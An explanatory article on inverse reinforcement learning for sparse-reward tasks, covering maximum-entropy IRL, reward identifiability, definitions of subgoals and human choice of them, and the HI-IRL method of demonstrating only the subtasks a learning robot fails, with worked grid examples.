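# Human feedback on subgoals for learning rewards in sparse-reward tasks

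## Inferring a reward when success is rare

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries out actions and learns to choose those that bring it the most reward. Someone must first write a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to whatever the agent might do, and this is hard for many tasks. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a person performs the task, and the program infers a reward function that would explain what the person did. IRL suits tasks that people do easily but would struggle to put into a formula, such as walking or driving.

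Both kinds of learning are difficult on long tasks where only the finished task counts. The agent gets no signal along the way, and the person may have to demonstrate the whole task many times. One remedy is for the person to name some intermediate states, or subgoals, and then help only on the parts where the agent fails. Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) proposed this for IRL in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

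### A robot and two rooms

Suppose that a robot starts in one room and must reach a target in the next, through a single doorway. The floor is a grid of squares. The robot's position is its state, and a move to a neighbouring square is an action. One attempt produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and the number of steps in it is the horizon. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The reward function attaches a number to each state or action, and the agent tries to maximise the expected sum of these numbers over the trajectory,

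$$G=\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Together with the probabilities of moving from state to state, these pieces make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field.

The obvious reward for the robot is 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, which researchers call a sparse reward. It is easy to write and expresses exactly what the owner wants, but an untrained robot can learn almost nothing from it. If the crossing takes 20 choices between two options, and one wrong choice makes the attempt fail, a robot that chooses at random succeeds on average once in $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) attempts. Every failure gets the same zero, whether the robot went wrong at the first choice or the nineteenth.

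With an added reward at the doorway, after choice 10, the robot needs about $2^{10}$ attempts, or 1,024, to find the doorway, and about as many again to find the target from there. This reduces the total from about a million attempts to about two thousand. The reduction depends on the robot repeating the first 10 choices once it has learned them. If it keeps choosing at random before the doorway, it still needs about a million attempts. The reduction also depends on where the reward is placed. A reward after choice 2 would leave a second search of $2^{18}$ attempts, about 262,000.

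Pan and colleagues rejected the idea of letting the robot keep trying until it succeeds by chance and then treating that run as a demonstration. They argue that this is highly inefficient in large state spaces and that the lucky run may be a poor one to copy.

### From demonstrations to a reward

IRL usually describes each state $s$ with a list of measurable features $f_s$ and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(s)=\theta^\top f_s$. The total reward of a trajectory is the weights $\theta$ times the trajectory's feature counts, $f_\tau$. The learner can therefore aim to match the expert's expected feature counts, because an agent that matches them earns the same expected reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are.

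Many different mixtures of trajectories have the same average counts, however. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice by taking the mixture with the highest entropy, which is to say the one that shows no preference beyond what the matching of counts requires. In a world where each action has one certain result, that mixture has a simple form:

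$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\tau)}{Z(\theta)}.$$

The constant $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. A clumsy demonstration is possible under the model, but less likely than a good one. The formula is still in use, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) presents the same distribution and fitting method.

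Fitting means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, is the gap between two sets of feature counts:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\tilde f-\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)\,f_\tau .$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the expert's average count and the sum is the agent's expected count. (Pan and colleagues write the difference as agent minus expert because they minimise an error, whereas Ziebart and colleagues maximise a likelihood.) The algorithm repeatedly works out how an agent would behave under the current weights, then adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two counts closer.

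For example, suppose the robot has only four possible trajectories, described by two features: whether it passes the doorway and whether it bumps into furniture. The expert gives one demonstration, passing the doorway without a bump, so the expert's counts are (1, 0). With both weights at zero, the four trajectories are equally likely, and the agent's expected counts are (0.5, 0.5). The gradient is (0.5, −0.5), so with a step size of 1, these are the new weights.

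| Trajectory | Feature counts (doorway, bump) | Probability before | Reward after update | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the doorway, no bump | (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.387 |
| Through the doorway, bump | (1, 1) | 0.250 | 0 | 0.235 |
| Stays in first room, no bump | (0, 0) | 0.250 | 0 | 0.235 |
| Stays in first room, bump | (0, 1) | 0.250 | −0.5 | 0.143 |

The agent's expected counts are now about (0.62, 0.38), and the next gradient is smaller, (0.38, −0.38). The gradient never reaches zero in this example, because only infinite weights would raise the probability of the doorway to 1. In practice the programmer stops updating the weights at some point or penalises large ones.

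Real tasks have many more than four trajectories, and the number grows exponentially with the horizon, so Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them. A backward pass from the end of the task gives the probability of each action in each state. A forward pass from the start then gives the expected number of visits to each state, which is all the gradient requires. They used this method to fit a model of Pittsburgh's road network, with over 300,000 road segments as states, to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that picks the fastest route. The drivers produced more than 100,000 miles of demonstrations with no extra effort because they were working anyway, but a person teaching a robot has no such supply.

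The exponential formula also has a flaw when actions have uncertain results. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example. A safe route always reaches the goal, worth 1, in two moves. A shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Applied to this case, the simple formula treats the shortcut's good outcome as one the agent can choose, with a fixed penalty of $\log 2$, about 0.69. With heavy enough discounting, the formula favours the shortcut, although the safe route always has the higher expected return. The later "causal" version removes the flaw by conditioning each choice only on what the agent could know when it made it.

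### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even when the fit is perfect, nobody can generally tell whether the program has found the reward the demonstrator had in mind. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated behaviour. Any other constant reward does the same, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) adds constraints to rule out such degenerate cases. Subtler ambiguities remain, but the maximum-entropy model avoids the all-zero reward without added constraints, because zero weights make the demonstration no more likely than any other behaviour (0.25 in the table, against 0.39 after one update).

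A count by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, shows how large they are. They assume a demonstrator who favours better actions but gives every action some probability, and an observer who knows these probabilities exactly. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ unknown numbers. The observer learns only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. For a robot with 100 squares and four moves, that is 300 facts about 400 unknowns, and 100 numbers stay free. Cao and colleagues prove that one can pick any value function $v$, meaning any set of figures for how much each state promises from there on, and find exactly one reward that yields both $v$ and the observed policy $\bar\pi$:

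$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\bar\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+v(s).$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how random the demonstrator is, and $\mathcal T$ gives the probability of each next state. We cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an action gives reward immediately or leads to a state that makes later reward more likely.

Potential shaping is closely related to this freedom. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of the task. Along a trajectory the additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. A reward of 1 at the target can therefore have the same best policy as one that also rewards the robot for each step nearer to the target. Optimal crossings, however many are observed, cannot show which of the two the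 demonstrator had in mind, so IRL on a sparse-reward task may return a reward that is not sparse.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to the reward cannot be detected from demonstrations, even with unlimited data, under several models of the demonstrator. The reward is most ambiguous when the demonstrator is optimal. In states that such a demonstrator never visits, the reward can take almost any value, as long as entering those states does not become attractive. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly finds that, for demonstrators with some randomness, the data determine the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in states the expert never visits.

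How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. If the robot only has to cross the same two rooms, Skalse and colleagues find the ambiguity mostly harmless, because any reward that fits an optimal demonstrator leads to the same optimal behaviour. This guarantee no longer holds if the robot uses the reward in a place where its actions have different effects. If the reward may depend on where an action leads, a reward that fitted the original data perfectly can take any value there.

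More demonstrations in the same rooms will not resolve this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from a demonstrator who pursues the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors. Gleave and Toyer mention that the user could also be asked to compare pairs of behaviours, though this takes more mental effort. All of these results assume that the program has the right model of how the demonstrator chooses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the model will never be exactly right for humans, since most algorithms treat people as optimisers who make random mistakes.

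Human help with subgoals leaves the same ambiguity. A demonstration of one stretch of the crossing still shows behaviour in only one environment, so it cannot identify the true reward where full demonstrations fail to. The argument for subgoal help must be that it produces a usable reward with less human work.

### Exploration and coverage

The figure of a million attempts in the 20-choice example applies to an agent that has to discover the reward by exploring, not to an IRL learner. A single demonstration shows an IRL learner all 20 correct choices in order, so the learner does not need to find the target by chance.

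The IRL learner may lack examples of the right states. Pan and colleagues observe that experts usually demonstrate a whole task without regard to which parts the learner finds difficult. In their example of a car that has to park, driving along the road is easy, but finding the point at which to turn is hard. Suppose that the robot has ten demonstrations of 40 steps each, which give it 400 examples, ten of them at the doorway. Suppose also that a crossing takes 20 choices, and that the robot gets each of the other 19 right 99% of the time but the one at the doorway right only half the time. It then completes 41% of its crossings. Perfecting the other 19 choices would raise this only to 50%, while bringing the doorway choice up to 99% would raise it to 82%. An eleventh full demonstration would add just one example at the doorway and 39 elsewhere.

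Dangerous states can be even rarer. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) note that the risky situations in which people most want reliable behaviour may be rare in demonstration data. Their test grid contains a "jail" square with a negative reward, which the agent can enter but never leave. A competent expert who starts elsewhere has good reason to avoid the square, so the demonstrations provide little direct evidence about its reward. A learner that misjudges the square and enters it cannot recover within that attempt.

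The two difficulties meet when IRL works out how an agent would behave under the current reward, which it must do in each round. Pan and colleagues, like Ziebart and colleagues, give the program a full map of where each action leads, so it can calculate this behavior. Without such a map, the agent has to gather experience by acting, and exploration becomes a problem again, this time under the inferred reward. A twin that rewards each step nearer the target would make the search easier, but the fitting doesn't guarantee that the program will choose that one.

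### Three things to save

A method called "efficient" may need little human data, few environment steps or little computation. Human data is whatever people supply, such as demonstrations, labels and answers to questions. Environment steps are the agent's moves in the world or in a simulator. Computation is the processor time used for planning and fitting.

A method can reduce environment steps, computation or human effort without changing the other two, or it can reduce one by using more of another. The reward at the doorway reduces environment steps, but a person has to choose the doorway. The two passes of Ziebart and colleagues reduce computation and need just as many demonstrations as before. Bajgar and colleagues use more computation to reduce the amount of human data needed. Before each request, their program simulates many possible demonstrations from different starting squares, then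 asks the expert to start from the square where a demonstration is expected to be most informative.

Pan and colleagues measure their saving in demonstration steps, which are human data. Their agent has to attempt each subtask before anyone knows whether it needs help, and those attempts use environment steps. Their result is therefore not evidence that subgoals make exploration faster. Testing that claim requires separate reinforcement learning experiments.

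## What counts as a subgoal and who can name one

Someone who wants to help the robot across the two rooms would probably name the doorway as a subgoal. Pan and colleagues give a reason for that choice: the robot cannot reach the target without passing through it. Their definition takes every possible trajectory $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_x$ from a chosen start to the goal and keeps only the states that all of them share:

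$$S_{sub}=\bigcap_{i=1}^{x}\xi_i .$$

An expert's trajectory should contain each subgoal with probability close to 1. Pan and colleagues don't require exactly 1, because some tasks have interchangeable subgoals, such as different exits from the same room.

### One door, two doors and steps in any order

The definition works well with a single doorway. The shared states are the start, the target and the doorway, because the robot can walk around any other square. But if the doorway opened into a corridor one square wide and ten squares long, all ten squares would qualify, and naming all ten would hardly help more than naming one. The definition therefore includes some necessary states that are useless as subgoals.

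With a second door, some trajectories use one door and some use the other, so only the start and the target are in all of them. If experts use the doors equally often, the fraction of their trajectories that includes a given door is one half, far from 1. Pan and colleagues note that every trajectory still passes through at least one of the exits. The pair of doors is therefore a subgoal, although neither door is one alone, and the person has to name the doors as a set, such as by saying "either door will do".

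Under the condition on expert trajectories, unnecessary states can also count as subgoals. If the expert always uses the nearer of two doors, every demonstration contains that door, even though the robot could have used the other one. Demonstrations alone cannot show whether a state was necessary or merely convenient, but the person can add that information by naming subgoals.

Tasks whose steps can be done in any order cause a different problem. Suppose the robot must collect a key, a torch and a map before it leaves, so its state has to include what it is carrying. There are six possible orders and eight combinations of items, but only carrying nothing and carrying everything occur in all six orders. Carrying only the key occurs in two. The intersection therefore leaves out the three subgoals that anyone would name, which are collecting each of the items. Defining a subgoal as a condition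 that many states can satisfy brings them back, because "the robot has the key" becomes true at some point in every successful trajectory.

The person would still have to pick one of the six orders arbitrarily, because Pan and colleagues' method requires the agent to reach the subgoals one after another. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) let the subgoals form a partial order, in which several may come next, so the person would not have to choose an order. They also define a subgoal more loosely, as the goal of any subtask into which someone has divided the task. Their experiments use only fixed sequences.

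### Bottlenecks and landmarks

Researchers in reinforcement learning often look for subgoals at bottlenecks. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) describes bottlenecks as narrow segments between densely connected clusters of states. One measure of a bottleneck is betweenness centrality, the share of shortest paths that pass through a state, averaged over all possible starts and goals. Solway and colleagues credit Şimşek and Barto with a method that selects states with higher betweenness than the states around them.

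Suppose that each of the robot's two rooms has 50 squares. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of squares, 2,500 have one square in each room, so the single doorway lies on 51% of the shortest paths. For the robot's own task, the figure is 100%. Betweenness describes the whole map, whereas Pan and colleagues' definition describes one task on it. A robot that starts and finishes in the same room doesn't need the doorway, but the doorway is still a bottleneck. Adding a second door affects betweenness less than it affects the intersection. If the shortest paths between the rooms divide evenly, each door lies on about 25% of all shortest paths, but the intersection no longer includes either door.

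Landmarks, a concept from classical planning, are closer to Pan and colleagues' definition. A classical planner works from a list of facts about the world and a description of which facts each action requires and changes. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that solves the task. Since a fact covers only part of a state, "the robot has the key" is a landmark whatever else the robot is carrying. Planners also use disjunctive landmarks, sets of facts where at least one must become true, such as being at either of two doors. Landmarks therefore handle both cases in which the intersection of states fails. But someone must first describe the world as a list of facts, which a robot with a camera does not have.

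### From an exact state to a sentence

A person can express a subgoal in several forms. The forms easiest for the person tend to require the most from the agent's perception.

| Form | Example | What the person supplies | What the agent must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state | One square of the grid | A state, in the agent's own terms | Identify its own state exactly |
| Region | A circle around the doorway | A centre and a tolerance | Measure how far it is from the centre |
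| Test | "Holding the key" | A condition, with a rule or examples to define it | Detect whether the condition is true |
| Keyframe | A robot arm posed just above a cup | A recorded snapshot of the right moment | Compare its situation with the snapshot, and ignore irrelevant differences |
| Sentence | "Go to where you can grip the box" | A description in everyday words | Connect the words to what it senses |

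The most convenient subgoal mathematically is an exact state. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) represent each subgoal as a reward function with a positive constant at one state and zero everywhere else. They argue that combining enough of these simple subgoals can produce the same behaviour as using subgoals with more elaborate rewards.

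A subgoal can be an exact position on a grid, where the robot either is on a square or isn't. In continuous space, an agent will almost never hit an exact point, so the subgoal needs a tolerance, and someone has to decide which measurements the tolerance covers. In one of Okudo and Yamada's tasks, an agent steers a ball around obstacles and achieves a subgoal when the ball enters a circle at any velocity, even in the wrong direction. This kind of subgoal wouldn't work for parking a car, which has to stop at a place from which it can turn without hitting anything. Pan and colleagues therefore define their subgoal as a set of suitable poses, each of which includes the car's orientation as well as its position.

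With a keyframe, the person doesn't have to write anything down, because they can move a robot arm into position and record it. But the recording contains every joint angle without marking which ones matter, so the person may need to record the same subgoal several times for the agent to identify what stays constant.

When people describe subgoals in sentences, a person or a program has to interpret them. Okudo and Yamada asked people to type subgoals for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a box and carry it to a target. They expressed the answers as conditions, with a margin of 0.01, on the 25 numbers that the simulator reports, including the positions of the gripper and the box. The agent learned from these conditions, so it did not have to understand the sentences. A robot without exact positions for its gripper and the box would need another way to recognise that it had reached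 a subgoal.

### One, three or ten subgoals

The person also has to decide how finely to divide the task. If the agent in the 20-choice crossing remembers each stretch once it has learned it, a stretch of $k$ choices takes $2^k$ attempts on average. The subgoals in the table are spaced as evenly as possible, and the number of checks includes the goal.

| Subgoals | Stretches | Average attempts needed | Longest partial demonstration | Checks per full run |
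|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One of 20 choices | 1,048,576 | 20 steps | 1 |
| 1 | Two of 10 | 2,048 | 10 steps | 2 |
| 3 | Four of 5 | 128 | 5 steps | 4 |
| 10 | Nine of 2, two of 1 | 40 | 2 steps | 11 |

The first subgoal saves by far the most attempts. Naming more than ten saves no further attempts, because the robot would need 40 attempts with ten subgoals and also with all 19 intermediate states named. An IRL learner copies the route instead of searching for it, so the relevant column is the length of the demonstration. If the robot fails at one choice, the person has to demonstrate at most 10, 5 or 2 steps. But with more subgoals, the person must specify more places and their order, and someone or something must check whether the robot has reached each of them.

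More subgoals can also impose a route that the task doesn't require. The 20-choice example doesn't show this because it has only one correct route. Suppose that both rooms are open floor, that the doorway is five squares across and five squares up from the start, and that the target is the same distance again from the doorway. There are 252 shortest routes to the doorway and 252 from there to the target, or 63,504 in total, and naming the doorway as a subgoal excludes none of them. Adding one subgoal halfway across each room can cut the number to 10,000. With ten subgoals along the diagonal, only 512 routes remain. The robot has to go through the doorway, but the other nine squares are only the person's preference, and a robot that has to visit all of them can't avoid one that turns out to be a poor choice.

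Extra subgoals may not make the search easier. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) judge a set of subgoals by the length of the resulting path plus the running time of the algorithm that finds it. In their grid example, a subgoal at the midpoint of the path reduced the work for two systematic search algorithms but increased it for a random walk, which might otherwise have reached the goal without visiting the midpoint. A doorway that is the only way through adds no detour, because even a random walk must pass through it to reach the goal. This is a good argument for Pan and colleagues' requirement that a subgoal lie on every trajectory.

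### Which subgoals people choose

Solway and colleagues tested whether people find bottlenecks without help. They first worked out the best way to divide a map. For each possible division, they calculated what share of all the policies available to an agent using that division would produce the shortest route between every pair of places. The best division is the one with the largest share, and it also minimises the geometric mean number of attempts the agent needs to find a solution by trial and error. On a map of four rooms, the best division cuts at the doorways.

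In the first of four experiments, 40 people spent 40 to 55 minutes learning only which of a town's ten locations were next to each other, and never saw a map. Each person then chose a site for a bus stop that would save steps on later deliveries. After an adjustment for chance, people made the two bottleneck locations their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others. Every location had three neighbours and came up equally often in training on average, so the participants must have worked out something about the layout as a whole.

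The bus stop might have prompted people to look for a central place, so the later experiments left it out. Ten people who had to mark the places on a shortest route, in any order, tended to mark the bottleneck first. Another 21 people judged whether a given place was on the route, and their correct answers were faster for places on the boundary between regions. The last experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with a problem that had two equally short solutions. Of 35 people, 17 mostly chose the solution that crossed fewer boundaries between regions, and seven mostly chose the other.

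These experiments used layouts with clear bottlenecks, on which most theories of subgoals make the same predictions. Correa and colleagues used a more varied set of 30 eight-location networks, drawn at random from 1,676. Of the 952 online participants who finished, 806 took short enough routes to stay in the analysis. Each person made 30 trips, then answered 21 questions about where they would stop along the way, what they would set as a subgoal, and where they would like to be able to teleport.

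Betweenness centrality predicted the answers better than any other measure that Correa and colleagues compared, including how often the person had visited each location. They had added short trips to less-visited locations during training so that the most visited locations would not simply be the most central ones. People who named subgoals more often also took shorter routes, but the correlation was modest (−0.29) and does not show that the subgoals caused the shorter routes. The stated subgoals matched actual behaviour only loosely. When someone had earlier taken one of several equally short routes, that route contained the subgoal they later named 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected by chance.

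People are unlikely to calculate betweenness, which requires finding all the shortest paths on the map. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, suggest that the preference may come from practice. They trained small neural networks to find shortest paths on the same 30 layouts, showing them equally short paths equally often. The networks still developed a small but consistent preference for paths through locations with high betweenness. If people learn in a similar way, someone who has often done a task should choose better subgoals than someone who has only read a description of it.

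### Whether an agent learns better from them

None of these studies gave the chosen subgoals to a learning agent. Okudo and Yamada did, but they used ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward, not IRL. They recruited ten people with no special knowledge of subgoals, half of them graduate students in computer science. Each person marked two subgoals on a map of four connected rooms and two in the task with the ball. Five other people, all amateurs in computing, typed subgoals for the robot arm.

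Only half of the ten people put a subgoal in a hallway between rooms, even though they had to choose as many subgoals as there were hallways on the best route. In the ball task, people tended to choose gaps between obstacles and points where the path branched. The five who typed their answers all gave the same two subgoals: reach a place from which the arm can grasp the box, then grasp it. To help them, Okudo and Yamada had added an instruction to teach the robot "like you would teach your child", because some people in a trial run had not known how to teach a robot.

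Two papers compare these subgoals with randomly chosen ones. The first adds a fixed amount to the agent's reward for each subgoal it achieves. The second, *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021), lets the agent learn how much each stage is worth. The participants in the two papers match in number, age and sex, so they are almost certainly the same people, and the papers do not count as independent evidence. The table gives the average number of training episodes (or epochs, for the arm) before the agent reached a set level of performance.

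| Task and standard | Added reward | People's subgoals | Random subgoals | No subgoals | People's significantly better than random? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, 50 steps | Fixed | 35.9 | 37.7 | 53.9 | No |
| Four rooms, 50 steps | Learned | 33.0 | 36.3 | 51.8 | Yes |
| Ball, 1,000 steps | Fixed | 63.7 | 72.4 | 101 | No |
| Ball, 1,000 steps | Learned | 56.7 | 89.1 | 101 | Yes |
| Robot arm, 60% success | Fixed | 75.1 | 175 | 110 | Yes |

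When the amount of added reward was learned, the arm never reached 60% success with random subgoals. Besides the added reward, the papers also differ in how often actions fail in the four rooms, which is a third of the time in the first paper and never in the second.

Okudo and Yamada offer a plausible explanation for the pattern. In the four rooms, about 65% of the randomly chosen states lay on an optimal route, so it was hard to choose badly. About 20% did in the ball task, and none did in the arm task. Human judgement therefore seems to matter most where few states are on the way to the goal. That is encouraging for difficult tasks, but the clearest result comes from five people who all named the same pair of subgoals, so it tests only that pair. In the four rooms, 1,000 learning runs make the averages precise for these ten people's choices, but another ten people might choose differently.

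Non-experts seem to choose reasonable subgoals when a task has visible structure and they know its layout. Okudo and Yamada expect that people would be unsure where to put a subgoal in a single open room, and suggest that demonstrations may suit such tasks better, but they did not test this. The whole approach also assumes that naming subgoals takes less mental effort than giving a demonstration, which they did not measure.

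A subgoal that makes sense to a person may also be wrong for the agent. In Correa and colleagues' model, the best subgoals depend on how the planner searches. Among their models based on planning effort, the one that used a random walk was the worst at predicting people's choices, yet an untrained agent explores much like a random walk. People choose subgoals that make a route easier for them to plan, and they may not know where the agent will get stuck until they have watched it try.

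## Demonstrating only the subtasks the agent fails

Pan and colleagues' method, Human-Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning (HI-IRL), uses the agent's own attempts to decide which subtasks the person should demonstrate.

### The learning loop

Suppose that the robot now has to cross three rooms. The route takes 40 steps, and two doorways divide it into subtasks of 10, 20 and 10 steps. HI-IRL works like this:

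1. The person demonstrates the whole route once or twice and names the two doorways as subgoals. The program fits a first reward to these full demonstrations, using maximum-entropy IRL.
2. The robot starts from a randomly chosen square and tries to reach the first doorway, following the policy that the current reward produces. If it gets there in time, it goes on to the second doorway, and then to the target.
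3. If the robot takes too long over a subtask, the person demonstrates that subtask only. The program adds this partial demonstration to the others and stores the robot's failed attempt separately.
4. The program refits the reward to all the demonstrations and failed attempts, and the robot tries again.

The loop runs for a fixed number of rounds, and the person has nothing to demonstrate in a round without failures. Naming a doorway as a subgoal only determines where the robot's progress is checked and where partial demonstrations begin and end. It doesn't add any reward at the doorway, and the program still learns one reward function for the whole task.

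Pan and colleagues define "too long" precisely. The agent "struggles" with the subtask from state $s_i$ to state $s_j$ if it has not reached $s_j$ within

$$step_{min,\,s_i\to s_j}+step_{thr}$$

steps. The first term is the smallest number of steps that the subtask can take, and the second is an allowance for exploration, which the programmer has to tune. Pan and colleagues set it to 20 for difficult tasks and 5 for easy ones. With an allowance of 5, the robot has 15 steps to reach the first doorway and 25 to get from there to the second. The same allowance is therefore more generous for short subtasks than for long ones: 50% extra time in the first case and 25% in the second.

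This rule requires the length of the shortest route. On a grid, the program can calculate that length if it has a complete map, but then it can also calculate the route itself, which is what the demonstrations contain in these experiments. In a task where the program needed human demonstrations, somebody would have to estimate that length or judge when the robot was stuck.

Partial demonstrations also complicate the refitting. IRL compares the expert's average feature counts with those of a simulated agent that starts from the same states. Suppose the robot has one full demonstration that reaches the target and three partial ones that end at the first doorway. The target's average count is then 0.25. If the simulated robot continues to the target every time, its average count is 1, and the program lowers the target's reward to close the gap. The simulation should therefore stop where each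 demonstration stops, but Pan and colleagues do not specify a stopping rule.

### Counting the demonstration steps

Suppose the robot learns the first and last subtasks from one full 40-step demonstration but then fails the 20-step middle subtask three times. With HI-IRL, the person demonstrates $40+3\times20=100$ steps. Repeating the whole route after each failure would take $40+3\times40=160$ steps, so HI-IRL saves 60 steps, or 38%.

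Demonstrating only the failed subtask saves more steps when the subtask is short and the robot fails it often. For a route of $L$ steps and $k$ failures on a subtask of $\ell$ steps, a person demonstrates $L+k\ell$ steps in total, compared with $L+kL$ if they repeat the whole route after each failure.

| Failing subtask | Failures | Steps with partial demonstrations | Steps with full repeats | Saving |
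|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 steps | 1 | 60 | 80 | 25% |
| 20 of 40 steps | 3 | 100 | 160 | 38% |
| 20 of 40 steps | 10 | 240 | 440 | 45% |
| 4 of 40 steps | 3 | 52 | 160 | 68% |
| 36 of 40 steps | 3 | 148 | 160 | 8% |

The saving is always less than the share of the route outside the failing subtask, however often the robot fails. For the 20-step subtask, that limit is 50%. HI-IRL therefore helps most when the robot fails only on a short stretch and the person has placed subgoals close to both ends of it.

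These figures assume that the robot needs the same number of repeats with either kind of help. A full repeat includes the 20 steps of a partial demonstration and 20 others that might also be useful. If the robot needed only one full repeat instead of three partial ones, the person would demonstrate 80 steps, fewer than HI-IRL's 100. Partial demonstrations also save no steps if the robot fails every subtask, as it may early in training, because demonstrating all three subtasks separately takes the same 40 steps as demonstrating the whole route. HI-IRL might then take longer to find all the failures, since the robot starts the next subtask only after completing the current one.

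The count also leaves out some human work. The person has to name the doorways and may have to put the robot at the start of the failing subtask before each partial demonstration.

### Learning from failed attempts

The agent's failed attempts require no demonstration from the person, and they show the program what to avoid. To use them, Pan and colleagues adapted a method by Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*. It divides the reward weights into two parts, $\theta_d$ for successful demonstrations and $\theta_f$ for failures. The reward of a state is $(\theta_d+\theta_f)^\top f_s$, and the updates are

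$$\theta_d\leftarrow\theta_d-\alpha\,(f^\pi_{\mathcal D}-\tilde f^{\mathcal D}),\qquad \theta_f=\frac{f^\pi_{\mathcal F}-\tilde f^{\mathcal F}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\tilde f^{\mathcal D}$ and $\tilde f^{\mathcal F}$ are the average feature counts of the successes and the failures. The agent's expected feature counts are $f^\pi_{\mathcal D}$ when it starts where the successes started and $f^\pi_{\mathcal F}$ when it starts where the failures started. The step size is $\alpha$, and a larger $\lambda$ gives the failures less weight.

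The first update is the ordinary maximum-entropy one, which brings the agent's counts closer to the expert's. The second does the opposite for failures. If the agent shows a feature less often than the failures do, the feature's weight becomes negative, and the agent will show it even less. Shiarlis and colleagues derive this rule by requiring the policy to match the successes while maximising its entropy plus

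$$\theta^\top z-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the gap between the agent's counts and the failures'. The first term rewards a large gap and the second prevents the weights from growing without limit. For any given gap, the expression is largest at $\theta=z/\lambda$, which is the formula for $\theta_f$.

Take the robot with four possible trajectories from the first table. After one update, its weights for passing the doorway and bumping into furniture were (0.5, −0.5), and its expected counts were (0.62, 0.38). Suppose it now fails an attempt, staying in the first room and bumping into a chair, so the failure's counts are (0, 1). With $\lambda=1$, the failure weights are (0.62, −0.62). Adding them to the existing weights raises the probability of the expert's trajectory from 0.39 to 0.57. With $\lambda=10$, the probability rises only to 0.41.

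But a failure may be partly right. If the robot passes the doorway but hits a chair, its doorway and bump counts are (1, 1) and the failure weights are (−0.38, −0.62). The program has penalised the doorway, although going through it was correct. Shiarlis and colleagues argue that this corrects itself. The update for successes keeps pulling the robot towards the expert's doorway count of 1. As the robot gets closer to 1, it also gets closer to the failure's count of 1, so the penalty on the doorway shrinks towards zero. The robot's bump count moves towards 0, away from the failure's count of 1, so the penalty on bumps grows.

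This matters for HI-IRL because it defines failure by a time limit. If a robot follows the right route but pauses too often, its attempt counts as a failure even though almost all the states it visited were good.

The method can become unstable because the program changes the success weights in small steps but recalculates the failure weights in full each time. Shiarlis and colleagues therefore start with a large $\lambda$ and gradually reduce it to a fixed minimum. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that this puts the emphasis first on finding good weights for the successes, and later on the failures.

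Shiarlis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. They generated successful demonstrations from a policy trained on a good reward, and failed ones from a policy trained on a bad reward. In one version, the failures came from an agent that sought out the obstacle. In another, the agent also headed for the target, so its behaviour was partly right. In a third, the successful demonstrations showed only how to reach the target, and the failures were the only evidence about the obstacle. In all three versions, policies learned from both kinds of demonstration scored higher on the good reward than policies learned from successes alone. In the first version, this advantage remained when they increased the number of starting positions for the successes from five to 2,000 and kept the failures at five.

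They also used data from a telepresence robot, which an expert had driven towards a person 47 times while avoiding someone else. The 59 failures came from a simulator, in which the driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. Nobody knew the true reward, so Shiarlis and colleagues fitted one reward to each set of drives and treated both as true. The method again did better than ordinary IRL, but the comparison used demonstrations generated from the fitted rewards, not the original drives.

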